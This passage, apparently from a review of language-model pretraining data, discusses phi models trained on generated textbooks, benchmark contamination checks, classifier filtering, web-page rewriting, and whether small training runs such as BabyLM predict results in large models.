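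Their detailed results are less reassuring. With a stricter definition of a close match, which removed only 42,500 exercises, 71 of the 164 test problems had a close match among the exercises.

| Model | 71 problems with a close match | 93 problems without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| phi-1 | 81.7 | 26.9 |
| phi-1, retrained without the close matches | 74.6 | 32.3 |
| StarCoder | 57.7 | 29.0 |

StarCoder also does better on the 71 problems, so they are probably easier or more common. But phi-1's whole lead comes from them, and the two models score about the same on the other 93. The retrained phi-1 keeps most of that lead, so phi-1 can't have relied mainly on near-copies. More likely, the exercises gave it a lot of practice at popular kinds of short problem, which are common in HumanEval.

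A test on 50 new, deliberately unusual problems, written by a separate team, supports the same conclusion. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, although Gunasekar and colleagues describe phi-1's score as significantly higher. GPT-4 graded the solutions on how well they showed understanding of the task, whereas HumanEval only counts working programs, so the gaps between the models on the two tests aren't strictly comparable. Still, phi-1 matched a model 12 times its size after training on less than a hundredth as much distinct text, not counting GPT-3.5's own training text. Phi-1 was also narrower, as it was specialised in Python and its performance dropped when a prompt contained grammatical mistakes.

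Outside researchers later tested the series on arithmetic. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a public test that many developers use. The new problems were so similar to the old ones that people asked to find the one new problem among five were right 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

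Phi models scored lower on the new problems in almost every version and size. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, though it still solved over half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model 25 times its size. Mistral's models showed a similar pattern, so the problem isn't limited to models trained on generated text. The leading commercial models' scores hardly dropped. On this evidence, the phi scores were somewhat inflated but mostly reflected real ability.

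### From 7 billion tokens to 3 trillion

Microsoft's researchers then applied the method to general language models. The later figures come from *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023), the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) and the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | Date | Parameters | Distinct tokens | Tokens read in pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
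| phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3 billion | 7 billion | about 50 billion |
| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3 billion | 30 billion | 150 billion |
| phi-3-medium | April 2024 | 14 billion | – | 4.8 trillion |
| phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | about 3.3 trillion | about 10 trillion |

In 18 months, the corpus grew more than 400-fold.

For phi-1.5, Li and colleagues added about 20 billion tokens of text generated from 20,000 chosen topics, covering science, daily life and other people's thoughts and feelings. They also trained two models of the same design, one on filtered web pages and code and the other on a mixture of all the data.

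| Test | Filtered web pages and code | Generated text and code | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 32.9 | 44.4 | 44.9 |
| HumanEval, programming | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 |
| GSM8k, arithmetic | under 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 |

Generated text greatly improved arithmetic scores but made no difference on HellaSwag. The gains are largest where the test questions look most like textbook exercises, and later phi models turned out to be overfitted to GSM8k, an arithmetic test. The model trained on the mixture did best on all five tests, but it was also trained on twice as many tokens as phi-1.5.

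The method seemed to help less as the models grew. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, some test scores improved much less between 7 and 14 billion parameters than between 3.8 and 7 billion. The developers suspected that the mix of training text was not yet right for the larger model.

By phi-4, the developers were using ordinary text on a large scale again.

| Source | Share of training | Distinct tokens | Passes |
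| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, partly generated | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and similar sources | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Generated and rewritten text makes up 55% of the tokens phi-4 was trained on but 18% of the distinct tokens. In a smaller trial, Abdin and colleagues found that repeating the generated text more times improved MMLU scores more than adding new web pages did. They think generated text is easier to learn from because a language model wrote it one token at a time, so each step follows from the text before it. A person's solution to a mathematical problem may begin with the answer, which a reader could not yet predict.

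They kept the web pages mainly for their facts. A 13-billion-parameter model they trained entirely on generated text beat phi-3-medium by 12.1 points on HumanEval and 4.9 on competition mathematics, but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. With rewritten web pages as half of the text, the gap on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points. A generator prompted to write textbook lessons will leave out most minor facts, so a model trained on those lessons can't learn them.

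The finished phi-4 outscored GPT-4o, which helped generate its training text, on competition mathematics (80.4 to 74.6) and on the difficult science questions of GPQA (56.1 to 50.6). On SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4. Model size probably explains most of that gap, because Qwen 2.5, which also has 14 billion parameters, scored only 5.4. Phi-4 also scored below phi-3's 7.6, but phi-4's later training included examples meant to discourage made-up answers, which may have led it to attempt fewer questions.

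Abdin and colleagues tested Phi-4 on the American school mathematics competitions of November 2024, which were held after they had finished collecting its training text. It outscored several much larger models, so its mathematical ability did not come from leaked test questions.

"Phi-4 Technical Report" also reports that phi-4 matched or exceeded Llama 3.1 405B on many reasoning tests. The Llama model has 29 times as many parameters, but the Llama 3 family was trained on only about one and a half times as many tokens. In this comparison, the choice of text made up for a much smaller model but only a somewhat smaller amount of training text.

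### Filtering web pages with a classifier

Most developers of large models filter web pages much as phi-1's team filtered code. A large language model is too slow to grade the whole web, so developers have it grade a sample, then train a small, fast classifier to predict the grades. For FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational pages that several BabyLM entrants used, Llama 3 70B graded sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.

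DCLM, another open collection, starts with simple rules that discard pages that aren't in English, are too repetitive, or lack common words such as "the" and "with". Its developers then remove duplicates and apply a classifier, which leaves 3.8 trillion of the original 240 trillion tokens, less than 2%.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, measured the effect of such filters by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens from each source. The average score on 12 tests was 8.8 for web pages with an educational grade of 0 or 1, 11.8 for pages with a grade of 4 or 5, and 13.8 for DCLM. Since the number of tokens was the same for every model, the gains come from the choice of pages.

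It is less clear what a filter selects. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that filters are useful mainly because they remove large amounts of bad text. A small set of excellent documents works well for training a classifier but has too little variety for training a language model. Saada and colleagues (2025) found that filtering with a classifier can raise test scores without improving a model's predictions of high-quality text. This may be because classifiers favour pages that resemble test questions.

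### Why strict filters lose with large budgets

A strict filter leaves less text, so a developer with a large computing budget has to repeat it more often. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, worked out when the extra repetition does more harm than the filter does good. They used models that learn to match images with captions, which usually make many more passes over their data than language models do.

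One experiment started with 128 million unfiltered image-caption pairs and tested a popular filter that keeps the 10% whose captions best match their images. After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered data was 7.5 points ahead of the one trained on unfiltered data. Beyond about 450 million pairs, the unfiltered data gave better results. By then the model trained on filtered data had seen each of its pairs about 35 times.

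In their scaling law, each portion of the data has a utility b, and higher is better. When the number of pairs read grows from n₁ to n₂, the part of the error that training can remove is multiplied by (n₂/n₁)^(−b). Each further pass over the same data has a lower utility:

b on pass k = b × (1/2)^((k − 1)/τ),

where τ is the number of passes after which the utility has halved.

Their fitted values of b were 0.18 for the best tenth of the data and 0.10 for the fourth-best. Suppose each tenth contains 10 million pairs and τ is 4. Both figures are invented, but this value of τ is consistent with their finding that the best tenth becomes less useful than the fourth-best after four passes. The developer can use the next 10 million training examples for another pass over the best tenth or for new pairs from the fourth-best.

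| Pairs read so far, all from the best tenth | Utility of another pass | Error removed by another pass | Error removed by new, weaker pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 0.151 | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 30 million | 0.107 | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 40 million | 0.090 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 90 million | 0.038 | 0.4% | 1.0% |

A developer who can train on only 40 million pairs should therefore keep the strict filter, and one who can train on more should relax it. Goyal and colleagues estimated that it was best to keep the top 10% of the data for training runs of up to 100 million pairs, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

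Language models show the same tendency. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested filters that rank pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. Each tenfold increase in computing raised the best share of pages to keep by a factor of about 1.8 in one web collection and 1.4 in another. For a training run of 10²³ operations, the best share under the fitted formulas is the top 30% of the first collection and the top 10% of the second. If the formulas still hold at 10²⁵ operations, roughly the amount used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the shares rise to about 95% and 19%.

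### Is the best filter no filter?

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from the raw web text that DCLM started with and applied five filters to it. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on each version for as long as further training helped. They measured loss on three cleaner collections, including FineWeb-Edu, and testing on cleaner text should favour the filtered versions.

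The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on text from most of the filters than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered sample, even though less than a third of it was in English. This is partly because DCLM's full set of filters left only about 14 million tokens, which a model had to repeat constantly during training.

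Large models also coped with nonsense text added deliberately. The researchers added web pages with the words of each page in random order, up to eight times as much as the original sample. With enough training, the shuffled pages improved a 330-million-parameter model, except at the largest amount, where training stopped before the model could catch up. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" together, so a model can learn something from it. Random strings of letters did little harm to large models.

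False statements should be more damaging, because their form doesn't distinguish them from true ones. To see how common they are, the researchers had GPT-5 mini check web pages that shared keywords with exam questions. Pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by more than ten to one in each of the four subjects examined.

These results don't make filters unnecessary for current models, because unfiltered data needed more training to overtake filtered data as the sample grew. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it took about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered training on all 240 trillion tokens would overtake RefinedWeb, a looser filter than DCLM's, at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute they give for the largest pretraining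 run so far and ten times a forecast for 2030. The estimate extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so it could be far off.

### Rewriting web pages

Filters throw away pages that contain useful information in a poor form. Rewriting tries to keep the information, by giving a language model each page with an instruction such as "turn this into a list of questions and answers". Niklaus and colleagues describe several such projects:

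- WRAP (2024) rewrote web pages in other styles.
- Nemotron-CC, from NVIDIA, rephrased two trillion tokens, partly as question-and-answer pairs and lists of facts.
- REWIRE (2025) had a model plan and write improved versions of low-quality pages.
- BeyondWeb (2025) included summaries and continuations of existing pages.

Rewritten web text takes its facts from the original page, while generated textbooks depend more on what the generating model learned in training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes one set of generated textbooks for which the model was given only some keywords from web pages and had to supply the explanations and examples.

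Each project reported gains over a different baseline, so Niklaus and colleagues compared the rewriting instructions under equal conditions. They had Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, rewrite pages graded high for educational value. They then trained 1.2-billion-parameter models of the same design on 21 billion tokens each, using either all rewritten text or half rewritten and half original.

| Form of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
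| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical problem with a worked solution | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Table with a question and answer | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers (Nemotron-CC) | – | 14.58 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Step-by-step tutorial | 12.32 | 14.30 |
| Wikipedia style (Nemotron-CC) | – | 13.14 |
| Textbook-style passages (Nemotron-CC) | – | 11.81 |

A model trained on the original pages alone scored 11.82, and one trained on DCLM scored 13.77. Rewriting the pages in the style of Wikipedia helped a little, and turning them into problems, tables or questions helped much more.

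Part of that gain may again come from resemblance to the tests. With a better rewriter, SmolLM2, the table format beat DCLM by 18.7 points on SQuAD v2, a test of questions about a passage. This one test adds about 1.6 points to its average score. For comparison, the four new formats led DCLM by 2.8 points on average with that rewriter. On HellaSwag, the table format scored below DCLM. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing the general quality of a text with its match to a benchmark's format. They also checked for leaked test questions and found fewer in the rewritten text than in the original pages.

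The rewriter didn't have to be large. Text from Gemma 3 1B gave better results than text from the 27-billion-parameter version, which scored 14.76. Only the elaborate REWIRE instruction worked better with a somewhat larger model. This result is plausible if the knowledge is already in the page and the rewriter only has to rearrange it. Using a small model also takes much less computation. Niklaus and colleagues produced the 486 billion tokens of their final dataset, FinePhrase, in about 14,700 GPU hours. REWIRE needed about 352,000 GPU hours to produce 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model.

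The variety of the generated text mattered more than how well the generator followed instructions. When asked for a mathematical problem and its solution, Qwen 3 produced both in all 1,000 sampled texts, while SmolLM2 finished only 68% of its solutions. Yet models learned more from SmolLM2's text. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 texts by Qwen 3 began with "Problem:". TinyStories had shown that tiny models can become fluent on highly repetitive text, but such repetition seems to be a disadvantage for learning a broad set of skills.

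### Where generated text needs ordinary text beside it

Niklaus and colleagues tested four formats both with and without original pages mixed in. Adding original pages improved the results for all four, from 0.1 points for mathematical problems to 2 points for tutorials, mainly by raising scores on tests of everyday plausibility such as HellaSwag. In a separate series, they varied the share of rewritten text from 10% to 90%. Every mixture beat DCLM, and the best results, about 16.8, came with 60% to 80% rewritten text. Phi-4's 55% is close to that range, though its developers chose it by a different method and were more worried about facts than plausibility.

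Rewriting can also lose facts. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) used a model to turn web pages into Wikipedia-style articles. The pages averaged 1,243 tokens and the articles 708, partly because the articles' length was limited. Some of the missing text was surely padding, but no one can tell in advance which details a later question will require.

Rewriting can enlarge the supply of usable training text by recovering it from pages that a filter would discard. When Niklaus and colleagues trained on unaltered pages with the lowest educational grades, the score was 8.83. Rewriting those pages as tutorials and mixing them equally with good pages gave 12.99, which is better than good pages alone (11.82) but worse than good pages mixed with rewritten good pages (14.30).

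The gain from rewritten text was 4.7 to 5.2 points across models of 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters, far larger than the differences between repeated runs. But every model was trained on only 21 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what large developers use. At that scale good web pages are not scarce, so the experiments show that rewritten text is better per token but not how much original text it could replace.

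### What the developers of large models do now

Large developers have adopted both methods without training on less text. Niklaus and colleagues note that several recent models used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining. The open models of 2026 were still trained on about 15 to 33 trillion tokens in total, more than phi-4 was.

Their filters have also become less strict in places. GLM-5's developers recover informative pages from lower-rated web text, as Goyal and colleagues would advise a developer with a large budget to do. NVIDIA put variety ahead of quality for most of Nemotron 3 Ultra's training. Its generated practice questions, like phi-1's exercises, helped with some tests far more than with others.

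Developers disclose too little to show how much each ingredient contributes, but better text has clearly supplemented the trillions of tokens in these models' training rather than replaced them. High quality at this scale also depends on quantity, because a filter as strict as DCLM's needs 240 trillion tokens to produce 3.8 trillion good ones.

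## Do findings from small training runs hold in large ones?

Developers test filters, corpora and training methods on small models first because training a large model for every candidate would cost too much. This works only if the candidate that does best in small models would also do best in large ones. Developers rarely find out, because they train one large model with the best candidate and never see how the others would have done. A few research teams have trained large models with several candidates to compare them.

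### How often small runs pick the better corpus

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models on 25 corpora, including FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and many differently filtered versions of them. For each corpus they used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random starting points. Every size had a budget of 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest models read 100 billion tokens. They then ranked the corpora by average score on ten multiple-choice tests, once with small models and once with the largest, and calculated

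decision accuracy = pairs of corpora that the small models put in the right order ÷ all pairs.

Twenty-five corpora make 300 pairs, and guessing would get about 150 of them right. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters were right for about 240 pairs, or 80%. Each of these models has 15% as many parameters as a large one and is trained on 15% as much text, so training it takes about 2% as much computation.

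Some of the 60 errors probably involve corpora that are nearly tied. Even at 1 billion parameters, scores for the same corpus varied between runs by a standard deviation of up to 2 points. In other cases, one corpus overtakes another as models grow, which can't be predicted from a ranking at a single size. It could in principle be predicted by fitting a curve to results from several sizes, but none of the eight versions of this method that Magnusson and colleagues tried picked the better corpus more reliably than a single-size ranking that used the same amount of computing.

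Results also depended heavily on the test. For ARC-Easy, a school science test, small models gave a useful ranking of corpora with about 1/100,000 of the target model's compute. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, even large fractions of that compute were not enough. When small models mostly guess, their scores hardly differ, but one may still give the right answer a probability of 20% and another only 5%. Ranking corpora by this probability raised decision accuracy on two programming tests from near chance to about 80%, but didn't help with mathematics.

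Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extended this idea by running small models on worked solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter model. They counted how often the next token was among the small model's five most likely predictions, giving common tokens more weight. This measure ranked over 85% of the pairs of corpora correctly with about 1/100,000 of the target model's computing. Ranking by test scores needed more than a tenth of that model's computing to do as well. But Patel and colleagues chose the measure from 80 candidates after seeing the results, so it may do somewhat worse on new corpora.

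A developer usually wants the single best corpus, and decision accuracy is only a loose guide to which one that is. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) calculates how much worse than the best option the chosen one could be, given how well a small test agrees with the real outcome. With 25 corpora, a small test can rank the worst one first while getting only 24 of the 300 pairs in the wrong order, a decision accuracy of 92%. Such an extreme case is unlikely, but it is a reason to test several leading corpora at the next size instead of one.

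### A learning rate that changes the winner

Researchers usually compare corpora using identical training settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that a developer will later tune the settings to the chosen corpus, so each corpus should be tested with the settings that suit it best. They found that rankings were most sensitive to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. In one test with a 125-million-parameter model, DCLM beat a version with stricter removal of duplicates but lost to it at a slightly higher learning rate.

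Their explanation starts from a single update. If η is the learning rate, the update changes the validation loss by roughly

−aη + bη²,

where a measures how well the update's direction suits the validation text, and b measures how much a large step loses by overshooting. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | a | b | Change in loss, η = 0.01 | Change in loss, η = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
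| Corpus A | 10 | 40 | −0.096 | −0.60 |
| Corpus B | 8 | 10 | −0.079 | −0.70 |

Corpus A is better with small steps and Corpus B with large ones. As the learning rate η approaches zero, the second term vanishes and only a matters. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a learning rate of 0.00001 or less, instead of the usual 0.0003. These models learn very little, but researchers only need them to rank the corpora.

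To test this, they tuned larger models separately for each of 23 corpora. At standard learning rates, the correlation between the small and large models' rankings of the corpora was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order. At the low rates, it was above 0.92 for all three types of small model. Using small models trained at the standard rate to choose a corpus could raise validation loss by more than 0.25.

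Wang and colleagues acknowledge that at a very low learning rate, the ranking mostly reflects how similar each corpus is to the validation text. The ranking may therefore undervalue text that helps only after long training. They tested models of up to 1 billion parameters and trained each one on its text only once. They leave repeated text and curricula, both common in small-corpus research, to future work.

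### Rankings that change with size

*open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) compared nine corpora at four model sizes, from 130 million to 1.7 billion parameters, with each model trained on 300 billion tokens. Most of the web corpora kept roughly the same order across sizes. The main exception was MixtureVitae, which contains much more mathematics, code, reasoning and instructions than ordinary web text. It ranked near the bottom at the smallest size and about level with FineWeb-Edu at the largest.

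Two of the eleven tests account for MixtureVitae's recovery. At the largest model size, it scored 39% to FineWeb-Edu's 26% on MMLU, the exam questions, and 49% to 21% on a test of common sense. FineWeb-Edu still averaged higher on the other nine, 64% to 59%. The smallest models were probably too weak to benefit from the reasoning and instruction text, so a developer who tested only at that size would have rejected MixtureVitae and missed its advantage on those two tests.

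Findings about filters seem more likely to hold in large runs. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports that the levels of text quality that helped small models most also tended to help larger ones.

The best number of passes over a corpus can change with model size too. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) repeated 100 million tokens of specialist text and mixed in general web text as 20% of the total. On mathematical and scientific text, a 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes than with 8. At 80 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss 0.10 lower than 16. At 520 million, the difference was about 0.5, and 8 passes gave the lower loss in all twelve pairs of runs, although 16 passes meant twice as much training. Reusing the best number from the 80-million-parameter models raised the larger model's loss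 by 0.85 on medical text and 2.49 on legal text.

The simplest of their formulas gives the loss for r passes and N parameters as

L = A + B/√r + P × N × r,

where A, B and P are fitted numbers. The second term is the benefit of more training and the third is the harm from overfitting, which grows with the model. The loss is lowest when r is proportional to N^(−2/3), so a model eight times as large should make a quarter as many passes. This overstates the change in at least one case: for the mathematical text at 520 million parameters the formula picked 4 passes, but 8 was better.

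Wang and Kanamori had more success with a shortlist. They used the loss curves of three small model sizes to pick three of seven candidate numbers, and for both the medical and legal text the shortlist included the best one at 200 and 520 million parameters. Testing only the shortlist at the largest size would have cut computing by about two-thirds, even counting the small runs. Stronger weight decay might also make the choice matter less, since it greatly reduced the harm from repetition in Lovelace and colleagues' experiments.

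An advantage can disappear even within the range of corpus sizes that BabyLM uses. In *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025), models trained on a hand-picked corpus scored slightly higher than those trained on the official one at 10 million words, but lower at 100 million. Each version was run only twice, so the small lead at 10 million words may have been due to chance.

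### Why loss curves cross

Suppose a standard method and a small-data method have these loss curves, where D is the amount of text in units of 10 million words:

- standard method: 2.0 + 3.0/D^0.25
- small-data method: 2.2 + 2.4/D^0.25

All the numbers are invented.

| Words of text | Standard method | Small-data method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | 5.00 | 4.60 |
| 100 million | 3.69 | 3.55 |
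| 1 billion | 2.95 | 2.96 |
| 10 billion | 2.53 | 2.63 |
| 100 billion | 2.30 | 2.44 |

The small-data method starts with a clear lead but has a higher limit, 2.2 instead of 2.0, and the curves cross at about 810 million words. A BabyLM team that tested only the first two sizes would report a win at both, and its only warning would be that the lead had shrunk from 0.40 to 0.14. If both curves had the same limit, the small-data method would stay ahead at every size, but its lead would keep shrinking.

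One cause of crossing is a built-in preference. In another invented example, a learner estimates how often "wet" is followed by "shoes", when the true rate is 30%. It starts with a guess of 20%, which it weights as heavily as ten observations. After ten real observations, its typical error is 8.8 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for a learner with no initial guess. After 1,000, both are off by about 1.4 points, because the guess now has little effect on the estimate. But if the guess always counted for half of the estimate, the first learner would stay near 25% however much it read, and the learner without a guess would overtake it. A network with a rigid assumption about sentence structure could have the same problem.

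Regularisation, which includes weight decay and other ways to limit memorisation, can also do harm when training text is plentiful. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs, an older type of network, on enough web text to keep overfitting minimal. Validation loss improved considerably when they turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout helps prevent overfitting when a network sees the same sentences many times, but with fresh text there is little overfitting to prevent, and the network still loses some of its capacity at every step.

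Small models also do better when trained on narrow or heavily filtered text because they have little capacity for anything else. This may be why most filters helped Mohri and colleagues' smallest model but did not help their largest ones when those were trained for long enough.

Some advantages grow with scale instead. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Several later improvements to the transformer together reduced the computing needed by nearly the same proportion at every size tested. A small experiment would therefore estimate the benefit of those improvements correctly but badly underestimate the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. The largest of these models had only 29 million parameters, so applying this pattern to commercial sizes is an extrapolation.

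### Larger models built with BabyLM methods

Several larger projects have used the network designs that did best in the BabyLM Challenge. LTG-BERT's developers soon applied its design to Norwegian. In *NorBench*, Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023) trained the resulting NorBERT 3 models on about 25 billion words. The table compares them with earlier Norwegian models after fine-tuning.

| Model | Parameters | Question answering | Judging grammar | Sentiment of reviews |
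| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NorBERT 2 | 125 million | 76.6 | 56.1 | 73.5 |
| NB-BERT, base | 178 million | 79.1 | 58.1 | 74.3 |
| NorBERT 3, base | 123 million | 86.2 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| NB-BERT, large | 355 million | 87.0 | 59.7 | 79.2 |
| NorBERT 3, large | 353 million | 88.7 | 61.0 | 79.2 |

The design clearly works with 250 times as much text as it was made for, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the NorBERT 3 models' lead comes from the design. These models also had a different corpus and eight times as many training steps as the original BERT, and nobody trained an ordinary BERT on the same text for as long. The lead over NB-BERT is much smaller for the large models, though the smaller NB-BERT started from a multilingual model and the larger one did not.

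The HPLT project, which collects web text in many languages, has a similar gap in its evidence. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that LTG-BERT models in 52 languages beat established multilingual models on most basic language tasks. The researchers were testing the corpus, so they kept the design of their previous models. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), they switched to GPT-BERT and trained models in nearly 60 languages. These outscored almost all the earlier models on MultiBLiMP, the multilingual agreement test, but the researchers had changed the corpus as well as the design.

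GPT-BERT doesn't always outperform other models, even when training text is limited. *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a collection of child-oriented text in 45 languages, reports that GPT-2 models consistently beat GPT-BERT. The researchers hadn't searched for good GPT-BERT settings, so the result mainly shows that GPT-BERT's advantage depends on well-chosen settings.

NorMistral-11B is the only large model with a direct control. In *Small Languages, Big Models*, Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) continued training an existing 12-billion-parameter causal model on 250 billion tokens, mostly in Norwegian and related languages. Following GPT-BERT, they used masked prediction for 10% of the training and causal prediction for the rest. As the control, they trained a version with causal prediction only.

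| Test | Causal only | 90% causal, 10% masked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Sentiment | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Norwegian quiz questions | 59.0 | 55.4 |
| Translation from English | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Average | 67.7 | 67.6 |

Mixing in masked prediction brought no overall gain. The team's explanation is that a little masked training at the end could hardly change a model that had already had far more causal training. The mixed model's scores are identical to NorMistral's after 10,000 of its 60,000 steps, so the comparison apparently covers only an early stage. It therefore does not show whether the method would help a large model trained with it from the beginning.

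The mixed training may help with fine-tuning. On the question-answering test, NorMistral scored 92.2 when the fine-tuned model could read the passage in both directions and 90.4 when it could read only from left to right. Without the same test on a purely causal model, it isn't clear how much the masked training contributed.

### A cheap laboratory or the wrong conditions?

*Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge* (2023) describes small-scale pretraining as a sandbox for techniques that could later work on larger datasets. The best argument for this is that small runs need far less compute. With the compute for one 1-billion-parameter run in DataDecide, a team could train more than 40 models of 150 million parameters, enough to repeat each experiment and remove one component at a time. For example, *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes using BabyLMs to study how to reduce bias during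 pretraining. Training on limited data may also become more relevant to large developers if they run short of new text and have to repeat more of what they have.

Critics can reply that BabyLM's runs are very different from the small runs that predict large ones. DataDecide's 150-million-parameter models were trained on up to 15 billion tokens, more than a hundred times BabyLM's larger word limit, and were scaled-down copies of the target runs. BabyLM teams train repeatedly on a tiny corpus, and their models are judged largely on grammar, where models trained on billions of words have little left to gain. A method can win under those conditions by preventing memorisation, which is a minor problem for a model trained on trillions of tokens, most of them only once or twice. DataDecide's 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether a BabyLM winner would help a large developer.

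The direct evidence favours the critics, since the one controlled test in a large model found no overall benefit. But a single test of one method, added late in training, is weak grounds for dismissing the whole field. BabyLM results are best treated as candidates for further tests at several larger sizes, against a well-tuned standard model. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the organisers' summary of the 2023 results, has a narrower focus and names cognitive modelling and languages with little text as the areas that future work could improve.

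### Languages and specialist fields with little text

For many languages, text is as scarce as it is in BabyLM. Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues found about 24 billion words in Bokmål, the main written form of Norwegian, and half a billion in Nynorsk, the other official form. For Northern Sámi, which has 15,000 to 25,000 speakers, they found 40 million words, which is between BabyLM's two budgets. Medicine, law and mathematics have more text, but far less than the general web.

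Researchers in these fields can start from a large model trained on other text, which BabyLM's rules forbid. In a matched test with 7-billion-parameter models, starting from an English-centred model instead of from scratch raised the score on Norwegian question answering from 43.7 to 64.8. NorMistral's training data also included related languages and repeated the scarcest text up to 16 times. NorMistral scored 50.4 for translation from English into Northern Sámi, compared with the original model's 6.5, though Sámi made up only 0.5% of the training text.

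Small models trained from scratch can still be competitive. *BabyLMs for isiXhosa* (2025) reports that ELC-BERT, the 2023 BabyLM winner, outperformed multilingual models on isiXhosa, a South African language. The researchers could reuse ELC-BERT's architecture, but isiXhosa has no public equivalent of BabyLM's child-directed speech and simplified encyclopedia articles. They concluded that the lack of such text limits what BabyLM methods can do for languages like isiXhosa.
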